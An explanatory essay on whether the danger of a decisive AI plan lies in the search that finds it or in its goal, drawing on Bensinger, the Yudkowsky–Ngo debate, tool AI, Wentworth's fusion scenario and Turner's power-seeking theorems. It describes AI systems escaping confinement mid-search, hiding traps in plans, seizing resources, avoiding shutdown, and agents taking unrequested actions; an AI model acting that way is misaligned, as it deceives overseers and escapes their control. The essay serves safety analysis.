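# Whether the danger of a decisive plan lies in the search that finds it or in the outcome it aims at

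## The dispute and the terms it uses

Researchers who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what makes a very ambitious plan dangerous. Suppose a computer system, a company or a government office works out a plan that would permanently change the world's strategic situation if someone carried it out. Some researchers hold that such a plan is probably dangerous whatever produced it, because most ways of reaching a very hard goal involve steps that harm people. Others hold that the danger depends on how the planner searches: which plans it may consider, how it scores them, and who checks the result before anyone acts on it.

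The answer determines which remedies can work. If the danger comes from the goal, redesigning the planner cannot remove it. A careful team with an obedient machine faces much the same danger as a careless team with an unruly one, and both would have to choose another goal or not carry out the plan. If the danger comes from the search, a better-designed search might find a plan that is both strong enough and safe, and reviewing plans and building narrower planners are worth the effort. A middle position is that most plans that would achieve the goal are dangerous, but a well-designed search can still find a safe one.

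### Plans and searches

A *plan* is a sequence of actions that someone could carry out to bring the world into some state. A recipe and a removal firm's schedule for moving day are both plans. Bensinger (2023), in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, reserves the word for sequences that push the world toward a state that is hard to reach, and he counts thoughts and written output as actions, as well as physical movements. On his reading, writing a memo to persuade a minister to build a dam is as much a step in the plan as the digging that follows.

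The *outcome* of a plan is the whole state of the world it leaves behind. People who set a goal usually think about only a small part of that state. Someone cooking for eight guests aims to feed them, but the outcome also includes the state of the kitchen, so a plan can feed all eight and still ruin the kitchen.

A *decisive plan* is one that, if it works, lastingly changes who can do what in the world. Buying the only well in a village is decisive on a small scale, because every household then needs the owner's permission to drink. A plan that prevented anyone from building a dangerous AI would be decisive on a world scale. Most plans, including most large and expensive ones, are not decisive. A new railway line, for example, shortens journeys but leaves everybody about as powerful as before.

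*Pivotal act* is a narrower term. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses it for a single action, carried out with an early powerful AI, that stops others from destroying the world with theirs. A pivotal act requires a decisive plan, but many decisive plans are not pivotal acts. A successful coup, for example, changes who can do what but doesn't necessarily protect anyone.

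A *search* is any process that produces candidate plans, scores them and keeps those that score well. A couple looking for a flat run a search when they score each listing on rent and distance from work, then visit the best five. A program or an organisation can do the same, and the searcher doesn't need to have wishes or motives. *Selection* is the part where candidates drop out, either because they fail a test or because others score higher. The smaller the fraction that survives, the stronger the selection. Hiring one of 200 applicants is much stronger selection than choosing 100 of them to interview.

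The *source of plans* is the probability distribution that supplies candidate plans before any selection for success. It affects which plans are selected, just as two employers who set the same test but advertise in different newspapers will end up with different staff.

*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that gaining resources and removing threats helps with almost any goal. Someone who wants to open a bakery and someone who wants to sail round the world would both benefit from having savings and from ending any lawsuit against them. In ordinary life, the tendency to seek such advantages does little harm because law, conscience and lack of means limit how far people take it.

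### Tools, agents and services

A *tool* and an *agent* may run the same search but differ in what they do with the result. Karnofsky described them in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) as two programs that both start by calculating which action would score highest on the available data. The tool then displays the result for a person to use or discard, while the agent carries out the action. His standard example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores several routes, shows the best one and leaves the driving to the user. A driverless taxi that picks the route and then drives it is an agent. Some systems can work either way. Watson, IBM's quiz program, acted as an agent on the television show *Jeopardy!*, but it could instead have only listed its best answers with their scores.

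An *AI service* is a system that does a bounded task with bounded resources in bounded time. The term comes from Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his earlier work on nanotechnology. *AI Services (CAIS)*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum that carried much of this debate, contrasts a service with an agent that pursues open-ended goals over an unlimited period. A translation agency works much like a service. It takes a document, a fee and a deadline, and its job ends when it delivers the translation. In EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), Drexler said that existing AI systems already broadly work this way. The term describes a system's role and doesn't specify how the system is built. Drexler had once envisioned a specialised system for each service, but he later noted in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* that a single large language model can translate, write code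 and answer medical questions.

Tools and services are easy to confuse because people propose both as safer alternatives to an agent. The definition of a tool restricts acting on the world, while the definition of a service restricts the size of the job. A program that books a flight within a set budget is a service even though it acts on the world. A program that spends ten years and unlimited computing power working out how best to run the world, and then prints its answer, is a tool but not a service, because its task is unbounded.

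### A running example

Bensinger illustrates his view with a plan to invent fast whole-brain emulation. Whole-brain emulation means copying the structure of a particular human brain in enough detail that a computer can run the copy, which would then think and remember as the original did. A fast emulation runs at many times the speed of a living brain. A group that owned such copies could put them to work as tireless researchers on any problem and get years of thought in weeks, so a plan that achieved this would very likely be decisive. It would be a pivotal act only if the group then used the copies to stop others from destroying the world.

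The goal sounds harmless, even medical, which makes it a good test case. One plan could involve decades of brain scanning, ethics committees and chip design, while another could start by taking over every large data centre on Earth. Both end with the emulation running, so a test that checks only whether it runs will pass both. Bensinger claims that the great majority of successful plans for such a goal are deadly.

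### Why anyone would want a decisive plan

Yudkowsky thinks humanity needs decisive plans even if they are dangerous. He gave his reasons in September 2021, when he debated the difficulty of AI safety with Richard Ngo in a series of written conversations. Ngo, an AI safety researcher, was the more optimistic of the two and said so.

Yudkowsky started from a forecast about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human intelligence. He expected that once AGI exists and its makers can scale it up to dangerously superhuman levels, only a very few groups will have it for a period of three months to two years at best. During that period, those groups can agree not to scale it up fully. Afterward, too many groups will have the code, and one of them will scale it up and destroy the world. In his view, someone therefore has to use the period to prevent this. He argued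 that doing so requires an AGI, because if people could manage it unaided they could do it today, and he knew of no act that would work. The act also has to be large, because a safe and modest use of AI would not stop other groups from destroying the world once the period ends.

Yudkowsky did not think that politicians, or possibly even his own allies, would openly consider any act large enough to be pivotal. He therefore used a stand-in example, which was to build self-replicating molecular-scale machines, release them into the open air, and use them only to melt all GPUs, the graphics chips on which most AI systems run. The example shows roughly how much power a pivotal act needs and how much outrage it would cause. He said that it would be needlessly hard to align, that is, to get the AI to do what its makers mean and nothing worse, because the machines would have to work amid all the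 complications of the open world. He had another act in mind that he considered easier to align, and he used the GPU example partly so that he could tell a shocked listener, "I don't actually plan on doing that." He did not disclose the other act, so readers of the exchange cannot judge how much easier it is.

His pessimism was about which acts would be enough. He said that if a machine-readable proof of one theorem would save the world, say because aliens had promised a safe superintelligence in exchange for it, he would turn to that line of research at once. Such a mathematics program might need only a very wide memory and a very deep search, without learning to reason about people. But he knew of no pivotal act that consists of proving theorems, recognising patterns or analysing data from an experiment somebody else ran.

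Ngo proposed several gentler candidates. One was for the AI to make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would then have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail, and he considered both more dangerous than designing molecular machines. Ngo also suggested monitoring every AGI project well enough for the United States and China to work together. Yudkowsky said this was either politically impossible or too leaky to last, and he asked why people had not done it already if the AI would contribute so little. Ngo's other suggestion was to have the AI produce arguments compelling enough to frighten the world's leaders into holding back. Yudkowsky classed this as superhuman manipulation, which he considered about the worst thing one could ask an AI to be good at.

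The retort about monitoring depends on political conditions staying the same, but Ngo expected them to change. He thought the first systems of this strength would produce great wealth and useful science, in a world that took AGI much more seriously than it did in 2021. Governments sometimes adopt measures they would have dismissed ten years earlier, without help from a superhuman planner. Ngo also remarked that the whole framing "builds in doom by default", though he called his own views on the geopolitics uncertain and agreed to argue within the frame. The need for a decisive plan thus depends on a forecast of a short interval, rapid spread and unhelpful governments. Someone who rejects that forecast can accept everything Yudkowsky says about the danger of such plans and conclude that nobody should make one.

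### How the debate ran, and who holds what

The argument predates the AI systems it now concerns. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised MIRI (at that time the Singularity Institute) for neglecting tool AI, which he thought far safer than an agent. Yudkowsky replied the same year that a machine that only shows plans has hidden dangers of its own. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected to the habit of picturing advanced AI as a single rational mind and proposed picturing it as a set of services instead. Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to the question in 2021, and in 2023 Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, stated the case against decisive plans in its most general form. In 2026 AI developers disclosed that some of their agents had taken unrequested actions on real computer systems, which gave people on both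 sides actual events to argue about.

In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Bensinger locates the danger in the task itself and calls it a common misconception that the danger comes from something murky about "agents". Ngo objected to an earlier version of the text on Twitter, and Bensinger copied the objection into the comments. Agents that try to achieve goals are exactly what worries Ngo, who called them "the core thing". Karnofsky and Drexler are closer to Ngo because both expect the design of the system to make a large difference.

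Yudkowsky is harder to place because he made both claims in the same conversation. He told Ngo that the search itself is dangerous once it is strong enough, whatever the details of the planning. About an hour and a half later, he said that the danger lies in the work one is trying to do, not in how one does it. The two remarks are consistent if any search strong enough to do the work is bound to run into whatever makes the work dangerous, but that claim needs its own defence. He also insisted that he was describing what happens by default with methods like the present ones, and that his picture of intelligence rules out very little in principle.

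Ngo conceded that for AI at the far limit of ability, one can say little about how the work gets done and has to reason mainly from the work itself. But he disagreed about systems just beyond human ability, which can make plans and do research that people cannot. He thought training might still tilt their search toward solving the problem and away from manipulating the people who carry out the plan.

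## Four ways a plan or the search for it can do harm

People who call a plan dangerous may mean any of four things. Suppose a householder asks a builder to draw up plans for an extension. The builder might knock a hole in a supporting wall to see what lies behind it, and bring the ceiling down before he has drawn anything. His drawings might include a back door that he will secretly keep a key to, because he means to burgle the house. They might show a sound extension whose foundations will block the neighbours' drain, because nobody thought about the drain. Or the householder might want to cut the neighbours off from the road, and the extension might do exactly that.

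A precaution against one of these harms may be useless against another. Someone who read the drawings closely might question the back door, but it would be too late to protect the ceiling. A more skilful builder would check for drains, but he would also be better at blocking the road.

### Damage while the search is running

A commenter on the conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky considered what could go wrong if someone asked an AI for a "nanobot plan", meaning instructions for building molecular machines like those in Yudkowsky's example. One worry was that the AI would escape the computer confining it and take over the world while its owner thought it was still working on the plan.

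The commenter thought that if a nanobot plan requires new scientific insights, the only way to get the plan is to build something like an agent that is trying to produce it. Such a system has to choose what to do next, such as rereading a journal article, thinking through a possibility or learning more boron chemistry as a side project. These steps are harmless as long as they stay inside the system. But seizing more computing power would also help it learn boron chemistry, and the commenter knew of no way to build a powerful agent that would definitely stick to internal steps.

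Karnofsky's distinction between tools and agents therefore offers less protection than it appears to. A tool leaves people to carry out the finished plan, but it could still affect the world while working the plan out. The danger depends on what the search can do. A route-finding program can compare millions of routes without seizing anything, because its search can only choose between stretches of road.

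The direct remedy is to change the search, for example by cutting off its network access, fixing its computing budget or narrowing the steps it can take. Reading the plan doesn't help, because the damage happens before the plan exists. An easier goal helps indirectly, because it takes less searching and so makes extra resources less useful to the system. But a badly confined system could still do damage while working on a harmless task.

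### A plan that is a trap

The same commenter also worried that the AI might run for a while and then output a booby trap that looks like a nanobot plan. People would follow the instructions thinking they were building nanobots and end up building something else.

The commenter saw two possible defences. One is to be confident that the AI is really trying to make a nanobot plan, which the commenter equated with solving the whole alignment problem. The other, which the commenter called "awfully fraught", is for people to understand the plan thoroughly once they see it, even though they could not have invented it. People can often check work that they couldn't have done themselves. Anyone who knows the rules can check a solved sudoku, however hard the puzzle was, because the rules cover everything that matters about the answer. But someone reading a recipe for an unfamiliar molecule could confirm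 that every instruction is feasible and still not know what the product will do in the open air.

Changing the goal gives little protection against traps. A system trying to deceive people could hide a trap in a plan for a bridge as well as in one for nanobots, although a simple goal allows a shorter, more familiar plan with fewer places to hide one. Changing the search would prevent the system from creating traps, but someone would have to confirm that the change had worked. Inspecting the plans may not be enough to confirm this, because a well-hidden trap looks like a legitimate part of the plan.

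### Harm that nobody asked about

Another commenter replied that a more central failure was the difficulty of posing a problem in a way that captures what people want, and cited *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020), a LessWrong post by the researcher John Wentworth. In his story, the narrator asks GPT-N, an imagined successor to OpenAI's GPT-3 language model, for a cheap, simple fusion generator that he could build in his garage. The design works. He shares it online, and the world soon has cheap, clean power. But he never thought to ask whether someone could easily turn the design into a bomb. He would have learned from GPT-N that this was possible if he had asked. With the design in wide use, other people will eventually work out how to do it, and then anyone will be able to build a thermonuclear warhead at home.

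GPT-N does no damage during its search, and the design isn't a trap. The narrator could have checked every part of it and correctly concluded that it was a good generator. Someone reading a plan will notice this kind of harm only if they ask the right question. Wentworth argues that people won't reliably do so, because powerful AI is most valuable for problems too complicated for humans, where the dangers are least obvious. He compares tool AI to a table saw, which is safe only if the operator uses it safely. An adult can see how a table saw might hurt someone, but Wentworth compares a person using powerful AI to a two-year-old playing on top of one. The narrator also can't correct his mistake afterwards, because nobody can take back a published design.

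Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on Wentworth's post that nothing is inherently safe. He said the usual case for tool AI is that a tool doesn't optimise against its users, which would avoid one class of risk. On that view, a tool that never sets traps might still produce the fusion design.

Wentworth answered with a story about an aeroplane, possibly the B-52, that had identical levers for the flaps and the landing gear, right next to each other. Pilots coming in to land kept retracting the wheels by accident, until someone put a little rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever. A designer who solves such a problem once saves users from having to avoid it every time.

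Shah found this clearer but doubted that relying on users makes disaster inevitable. He suspected that accident rates had been falling for centuries as people learned how accidents happen, and he thought they could keep falling towards zero. Disaster is not inevitable if the risk falls fast enough. For example, if the yearly risk starts at 10% and halves every year, the total risk over all future years stays below 20%. But people can learn from accidents only if they survive them and can correct their mistakes, and the fusion story is about a mistake that nobody can undo.

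A better search could remove this harm. Wentworth wants the AI to have its own model of what people want and to fit its solutions to that model. The commenter abramdemski suggested also requiring the system to believe that the user understands the implications of a request. The system would then have kept talking to the narrator until he understood and approved of the consequences for society.

Changing the goal to "a generator that nobody can turn into a weapon" would also work, but only someone who had already thought of the danger would add that condition. The narrator could instead have asked a broad question, such as whether publishing the design was a good idea. But he would then have had to trust the answer, and if GPT-N had called the design safe for reasons he couldn't evaluate, he would again have worried about a trap.

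### A goal that does harm when someone reaches it

A coup can go exactly as the plotters intended, with no side effects, and still be a disaster for everyone else. Fast whole-brain emulation could turn out the same way if its owners used the copies to dominate other people. Sometimes the people who chose the goal are harmed too. Wentworth observes that people sometimes get what they thought they wanted and discover that they don't want it, because they misjudged either their own wishes or the consequences. Usually they lose some money or time and move on, but they may not be able to move on after a large, irreversible change to the world.

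When the goal itself is harmful, the remedy is to change it or give it up. A better search would only reach the same goal more reliably. Reading the plan helps if the reader objects to the goal and has the power to stop the plan, but plotters who want the harmful outcome will approve of it. Developers could change the goals an AI will accept by building it to refuse harmful requests.

It isn't always clear whether the goal or the plan is at fault. The commenter Noosphere89 argued that the fusion story is really about a very dangerous technology becoming available to everyone, which could end badly even if people had solved alignment. On that reading, the remedies are to keep the AI model private and control what its users can do with it. Another commenter, Donald Hobson, considered the case in which any easy design for a fusion reactor could be turned into a bomb. Every plan that gives everyone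 garage fusion would then also give everyone the means to build a bomb, so no search could find a safe plan and the goal would be at fault. But if some easy designs can't be turned into bombs, a better search could find one.

The same test applies to decisive plans. Bensinger accepts that a few plans for a very hard goal may be safe. If one of them also meets the need, changing the goal isn't the only remedy.

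### The same plan from three authors

Imagine three copies of a plan for fast emulation, identical word for word. A committee wrote the first over two years, an AI wrote the second in an afternoon, and a machine that prints letters at random produced the third, by a coincidence too unlikely to happen in practice. Now imagine three identical worlds. In each, the same team carries out a different copy in the same way, without knowing who or what wrote it, and the author plays no further part.

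The effects are the same in all three worlds. If step 212 releases poison into a river, the river is poisoned whoever wrote the step, even if it was the well-intentioned committee. Bensinger makes a similar point about a plan drawn at random from all the plans that would achieve the goal. He expects such a plan to be deadly even though nobody behind it wishes anyone harm.

The plan's origin does matter to a team that hasn't decided whether to go ahead. Suppose the plan has 4,000 steps, and the team has time to check 400 of them and finds no problems. How the plan was found affects what the team should expect from the other 3,600.

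If the committee wrote the plan, its members probably drink from the river too, so they had a reason to notice the poison. The team can also call them and ask what a puzzling step is for. If the AI wrote it, the 400 good steps are evidence of skill, but a skilful system setting a trap would also write 400 good steps. If the plan came from the random printer, the team has no reason to suspect a trap, but it should expect step 401 to be gibberish. The team should therefore expect different things from the same text depending on where it came from. Once the team understands every step and all of its consequences, knowing the origin adds nothing to its estimate of what those steps will do.

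Bensinger also treats a plan's origin as evidence. He warns against judging powerful plans by the ones people see today, because humans made most of those, and humans largely share values and ways of thinking. He writes that AI "is drawn from new distributions".

A plan's human-like origin can also be falsely reassuring. Hobson gave an example under Wentworth's post. Suppose that 99% of the people who invent an easy fusion reactor realise that it could become a bomb and keep quiet, while the other 1% publish. A language model trained to imitate published writing would then produce the article of an inventor who missed the danger. How far the design can be trusted depends on which inventors the model resembles, and the careful ones published nothing for it to imitate. The fact that nearly all inventors notice such dangers therefore doesn't show that the design is probably safe.

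The plan's origin also matters because its author may still be active. The committee can disband and the printer does nothing more, but the AI may still be running, with whatever access it had during the search. Suppose step 300 connects the laboratory's equipment to the internet. That might be harmless if nothing tries to exploit the connection, but it could give an AI that is still online control of the laboratory. The effects of the same plan can therefore depend on whether its author is still running. If the team discovers a trap and discards the plan, the system that wrote it remains and may be writing plans for other people.

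"The danger is in the plan" and "the danger is in the search" can therefore both be true, because the first is about the effects of carrying out the plan, while the second is about what to expect from a plan before anyone has fully examined it and what the searching system may do in the meantime.

### Plans that leave choices open

The text of a long plan rarely determines everything people will do, although the thought experiment assumes that it does. Nobody can write down in advance how to respond to every possible combination of experimental results. Ten experiments that can each succeed or fail have 1,024 possible combinations, and forty have more than a trillion. The plan will instead contain instructions like "test several scanning methods and continue with the most promising", and someone will have to judge which method that is.

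If the original planner makes these judgements, identical texts can have different effects, because the planner's judgement still shapes what happens after the text is finished. The committee might drop a scanning method that endangers volunteers, while the AI might keep it because it is the fastest.

The thought experiment still works if the same team makes all the open choices in each of the three worlds. The plan then has the same effects in each world, and its origin matters only as evidence. But the team must be able to make those choices without the planner, and some plans may need a reasoner as capable as the one that wrote them. The thought experiment also works if every later choice counts as part of the plan, since identical plans then have identical effects. In that case, though, nobody can read the whole plan beforehand, because some of those choices haven't been made yet. For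 example, a reader who approves the sentence about the most promising method hasn't approved any particular method.

The random plan in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* avoids this difficulty because it is written in a formal language and someone carries it out by pressing a button. Any judgement it needs must already be in the text, perhaps as a computer program that makes decisions along the way. The plan itself is then dangerous partly because it includes this decision-making.

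The objection has no force against a plan that settles everything in advance, such as a complete design for a generator. It gets stronger as the plan leaves more for the planner to decide. In the extreme case, the plan is a single instruction to do whatever the AI recommends each morning. The text of that plan has almost no effects of its own, and faults in the search lead directly to harm. Decisive plans are probably fairly close to this extreme, because they take a long time and depend on discoveries and opposition that nobody can fully foresee.

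## The argument that most plans for hard goals are dangerous

The plan-space argument holds that most plans that would achieve a sufficiently hard goal are dangerous, whatever produced them. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Bensinger argues for this by imagining a plan chosen at random from all possible plans that would achieve a technological goal far beyond present human ability, such as fast whole-brain emulation. He expects that pressing a button to run this plan would kill everyone, "with very high probability".

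### How the draw works

The lottery can't give every plan an equal chance, because plans can be any length and so there are infinitely many of them. Bensinger weights them by length. He gives no formula, but commenters took him to mean that shorter plans come up more often. In a common scheme of this kind, each extra binary digit halves a plan's weight, so a plan *n* digits long has a weight of 2⁻ⁿ. A plan 40 digits longer than another is then about a trillion times less likely to come up.

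Nearly all the plans in the draw are gibberish, and most of the rest would fail. Bensinger's claim is only about the plans that would succeed.

### Three premises about successful plans

Bensinger's first premise is that reaching a hard goal usually takes knowledge and abilities that can also do a great deal of damage. For instance, a team trying to run a fast emulation would need to know in detail how neurons work and how they fail, and a maker of nerve agents could use the same knowledge. But having a dangerous ability doesn't mean using it. A hospital pharmacy holds enough drugs to kill many patients, but the staff have no reason to do so.

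The next premise, instrumental convergence applied to plans, gives a reason to use such abilities. A plan is more likely to work if it also gathers as many resources as possible and removes whatever might stop it. For example, an emulation project that rents one data centre may fail if the owner cancels the lease, which can't happen to a project that controls every data centre.

Extra steps make a plan longer, though, and the weighting penalizes length. If a plan already has an even chance of working, adding a resource-gathering step can at most double that chance, which under the halving rule makes up for only one extra digit. If the plan has one chance in a million, a step that makes success almost certain makes up for about 20 digits. Gathering resources therefore helps most when a plan would otherwise probably fail, as most plans for a hard goal would.

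The third premise is that people are both resources and possible threats. Human bodies contain usable matter, people need food, water, air and sunlight, and they could build a rival AI that carries out a different plan. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, illustrates how shortages turn harmless goals into rival ones. One person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be a cube. Both could be satisfied if everything were a red cube, but they become competitors if either project might fail for lack of energy.

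Together the premises explain how a plan with a medical goal could kill people as a side effect, but not how often that would happen. An emulation project needs a limited number of computers. Once it has enough for a 99.9% chance of success, taking over the world's farmland can add at most a tenth of a percentage point. But the lottery keeps every plan that succeeds, including those that take the farmland anyway. The share of deadly plans depends on how many successful ones stop acquiring resources when they have enough, and Bensinger doesn't estimate this.

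### A separate premise about AI

To extend this argument to AI, Bensinger adds that current machine learning is on course to produce things more like randomly drawn plans than like the plans of a civilisation of people like the mathematician John von Neumann. He admits that neither comparison is a particularly good approximation.

Someone can accept everything he says about the lottery and reject this addition. A person may believe that most of the berries in a wood are poisonous and still trust the berries at a greengrocer's, because the greengrocer doesn't pick at random. Whether AI systems pick their plans in a more human way depends on how developers train them, and we can't work that out from the lottery. One commenter noted that even the shared preference for simplicity may be misleading, because a rule that favours short plans is different from a training process that favours simple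 models of the world, which then generate plans.

### The work and the engine

Raymond Arnold, a member of the team that runs LessWrong, published a dialogue in 2022 that paraphrases and partly fictionalises a conversation he had with Wentworth. In it, the two imagine asking an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, for a plan to cure cancer. An optimistic researcher might expect about half of 100 such plans to be reasonable. Wentworth thinks this researcher badly misjudges the number of possible plans. In his view, most plans don't work, most of those that do involve gaining power, and most ways of gaining power are hostile to what people value.

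The dialogue's reason for that last step is that human values are complicated, so specifying them takes a lot of information. "Get the money" is a short instruction. "Get the money without doing anything people would object to" is useful only to someone who already knows what people object to, and a plan that spelled that out would be very long. If shorter plans get more weight, the careless version has a large advantage. But "ask the owner first" is also short, and it prevents many harms without listing them. Careless plans would have a large advantage over plans that ask permission only if asking made plans fail much more often, as it might if owners often refuse.

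Wentworth says in the dialogue that the problem lies in "the actual raw difficulty of the search", though people look for it in the AI that decides and acts. On this view, instrumental convergence is a property of problems and only indirectly of agents. Almost every route across a wide river uses a bridge, whether or not anyone travels it. Similarly, the plans in a complete list of ways to cure cancer would have steps in common even if nobody ever read the list. Wentworth therefore expects trouble both from an AI that acts on its own goals and from an oracle that has none.

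Yudkowsky gave similar advice in the comments on his conversation with Ngo. A commenter had distinguished systems that work internally by predicting and comparing consequences from "outcome pumps", meaning anything that reliably brings about some outcome, however it works inside. Yudkowsky replied, "Understand the work before understanding the engines", and told the commenter to forget the internal definition for the time being and think only about outcome pumps.

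Redesigning the planner can avoid the harm in a decisive plan only if that harm depends on the planner rather than on the goal alone. The same distinction applies to lifting a tonne of water ten metres. The lift takes at least 98 kilojoules whether a horse or a diesel engine does it, and anyone who knows the weight and height can calculate that minimum. They can't calculate how much smoke there will be without knowing about the engine.

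Yudkowsky granted that people have sometimes done this kind of work without the bad result he predicts, and that explaining why requires looking at the people and their circumstances. He didn't expect more general outcome pumps to share whatever made those cases turn out well. That expectation is about the systems that find plans, so his advice postpones the question of how to design them but doesn't resolve it.

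### How hard a goal has to be

Bensinger limits his claim to goals that are "sufficiently" hard, so it matters a great deal how hard that is. A commenter on Arnold's dialogue, apparently Ngo because the replies call him Richard, proposed replacing "cure cancer" with tasks ranging from beating a chess grandmaster and writing a Shakespeare-level poem, through founding a billion-dollar company, to taking over the United States, solving alignment and taking over the galaxy. The argument clearly fails for chess, since chess programs have beaten grandmasters without hurting anyone. He was willing to accept it for taking over the galaxy. The argument is worded the same way for every task, so something else has to explain why curing cancer would be more like taking over the galaxy than like winning at chess.

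One reply was that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the real world. Chess is both easy and isolated, the Riemann hypothesis (a famous unsolved problem in mathematics) is hard but isolated, and founding a company is neither easy nor isolated. This is a sensible way to sort the examples, but it doesn't establish where the danger starts. The next commenter asked why it shouldn't start with tasks half as tricky, or ten times as tricky.

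Another commenter showed that the amount of computation is the wrong measure of how hard a goal is. An unlimited computer could simulate arrangements of atoms until it found the smallest one that works as an OR gate, a basic part of a computer circuit. The search could be enormous, but it should be harmless if it tries only arrangements of about 100 atoms, because nothing that small could contain an AI. "Hard" in the plan-space argument therefore has to mean hard to bring about in the world, against obstacles and opposition.

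Decisive plans are hard in that sense, but that doesn't make all of them dangerous. Taking over the United States would harm people almost by definition. Solving alignment might also be decisive, and it is the kind of work Ngo hoped an AI could do safely. The lottery gives no independent way to tell whether a plan for solving alignment would be dangerous.

### Whether the argument is circular

A commenter on Bensinger's text agreed with his claim about the lottery but thought it "mostly circular". If short plans are much more likely to come up, a winning plan will probably be something like "run this program on your computers, then do what it says". The program would be an extremely intelligent AI, which would cause the disaster. On this reading, the lottery shows that powerful AIs of unknown origin are dangerous, which is what the argument was supposed to establish. The commenter expected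 such a plan to end in a takeover, but not necessarily in everyone's death. They also doubted that reasoning about strange, very short programs is much use for predicting how AI will go in practice.

The weighting makes this reading plausible, because a program that works out its responses as it goes is much shorter than a plan that lists a response to everything that could happen.

Bensinger replied that this adds a step to the explanation without making it circular. He argued that most random short plans that succeed at a hard enough task kill everyone. If they do so by building an AI, or an AI that builds another AI, he thought that was interesting but didn't think it showed where the danger ultimately comes from.

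He also had a practical reason for speaking of action sequences. If the danger lies in the sequence of actions, it remains when people carry them out. A person who mixes two chemicals while following a plan causes the same explosion as a robot would. People who think the danger lies in a program picture something like a lion and suppose that a cage will keep them safe, so they might let the AI recommend plans for people to carry out. Whether people could spot the dangerous step beforehand is a separate question.

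Bensinger is right that the argument doesn't assume its conclusion. Someone would have to think about the lottery to discover that winning plans involve building AIs. But the objection changes what his premises are about. If a typical winning plan consists of building an AI and obeying it, the AI gathers resources later, when it decides to, and the danger depends on what it is trying to achieve. A developer who rejected every plan that involves obeying an AI would face a different lottery. Bensinger's premises might still hold there, because a plan without an AI could also involve seizing data centres. But the most obvious route to disaster would be gone, and someone would need a new argument to show that most of the remaining winning plans are deadly.

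A commenter on Arnold's dialogue thought it more accurate to say that most *simple* plans that are likely to work go through a powerful goal-directed reasoner. For every plan to build such a reasoner and hand over the problem, there is a second plan, possibly very complicated, that directly lists the steps the reasoner would have taken. Suppose the first plan takes 10,000 binary digits to write and the second takes ten million. Under the halving rule, the second would essentially never come up. If every plan up to some large maximum length were equally likely, the draw would almost always produce a long plan, because long plans vastly outnumber short ones.

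"Most simple plans" is therefore the more accurate wording, but complicated plans aren't necessarily safe. A long plan that copies a dangerous reasoner's steps does the same harm as the reasoner. A careful committee could also spend years writing a long plan. The claim that most plans are dangerous depends on how the draw weights plans by length, so anyone who applies it to a real planner has to show that the planner favours simplicity in a similar way.

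### When gathering resources doesn't pay

Grace listed gaps in the basic case for existential risk from AI. Several concern AI systems and don't affect the lottery, but others bear directly on the claim that gathering resources helps.

One limit on the argument is time, since resources help only if there is time to get them and use them. Someone who cares most about winning their current timed chess game shouldn't spend the afternoon building up investments to pay for better chess in future. Decisive plans mostly don't have this limit, because they aim at lasting change and can take years. But a developer could choose a goal with an early deadline, and most successful plans for that goal would then have less time for gathering resources.

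Grace also pointed out that gaining power is itself difficult. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann's help. A somewhat superhuman planner might therefore be able to speed up one project but not overpower everyone else. In the lottery, a hostile step can thus lower a plan's chance of success. An emulation project that starts by attacking data centres instead of renting them will have armies to deal with. Bensinger's premise is strongest when whoever carries out the plan is already powerful enough to win such fights easily.

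A further doubt comes from Grace's distinction between a system that takes every effective opportunity to promote an outcome and one that merely tends to bring it about. A robot could keep a house tidy by following a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north", without ever looking for new ways to make houses tidy. A written plan could also be a list of such rules. It would be long, so Bensinger's weighting makes it unlikely, but it shows that a plan can bring about an outcome without seizing every advantage.

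### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known mathematical results about instrumental convergence. It considers an agent that moves between a finite number of states. A *reward function* gives each state a number, and a *policy* specifies what the agent does in each state. A policy is optimal if no other policy earns more reward.

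A small decision tree shows the main idea. An agent first chooses whether to let someone switch it off. If it is switched off, it stays off for good. If it stays on, it chooses between task B and task C and does that task forever. Suppose that only the final state counts and that the three final states have rewards of 3, 2 and 1, which can be assigned in six possible orders.

| Reward for being off | Reward for task B | Reward for task C | Best first move |
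|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Switch off |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Switch off |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Stay on |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Stay on |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | Stay on |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Stay on |

Staying on is best in four of the six cases. The proof works by swapping rewards. If switching off is best, exchanging the rewards for being off and for task B makes staying on best. Each of the two cases where switching off is best therefore has a partner where staying on is best, and staying on is also best in the two remaining cases. With 1,000 tasks to choose from and a different reward for each final state, staying on would be best in 1,000 out of every 1,001 cases.

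Turner and colleagues define "most" by counting. They take any reward function, shuffle its numbers among the states in every possible way, and count how many shuffles favour each action. When one branch contains a copy of the other's options and more, at least as many shuffles favour the larger branch. This result requires strict symmetry between the branches. A more widely applicable theorem covers agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited time, so that only the states they end up in matter.

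They define power as the reward an agent could expect to obtain from a state, averaged over many possible reward functions. If the rewards in the small tree are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that is off can expect a reward of one half. An agent that is still on can pick the better of two tasks, whose reward averages two thirds, so staying on gives it more power. In the video game *Pac-Man*, dying leads to a single final state, while staying alive keeps thousands of outcomes available. For most reward functions, an agent that maximises its average reward therefore avoids dying immediately, even though most of those functions look nothing like the game's own scoring.

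The paper acknowledges limits to its theorems. They cover optimal policies in finite environments, while trained systems are rarely optimal and usually see only part of their surroundings. The count treats every shuffle alike, although designers try to choose good rewards. The paper includes an environment in which seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. It also says that there is not yet a formal understanding of when power-seeking takes power away from others. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum listed further restrictions, including that the theorems don't apply in states from which the agent can take a reversible action.

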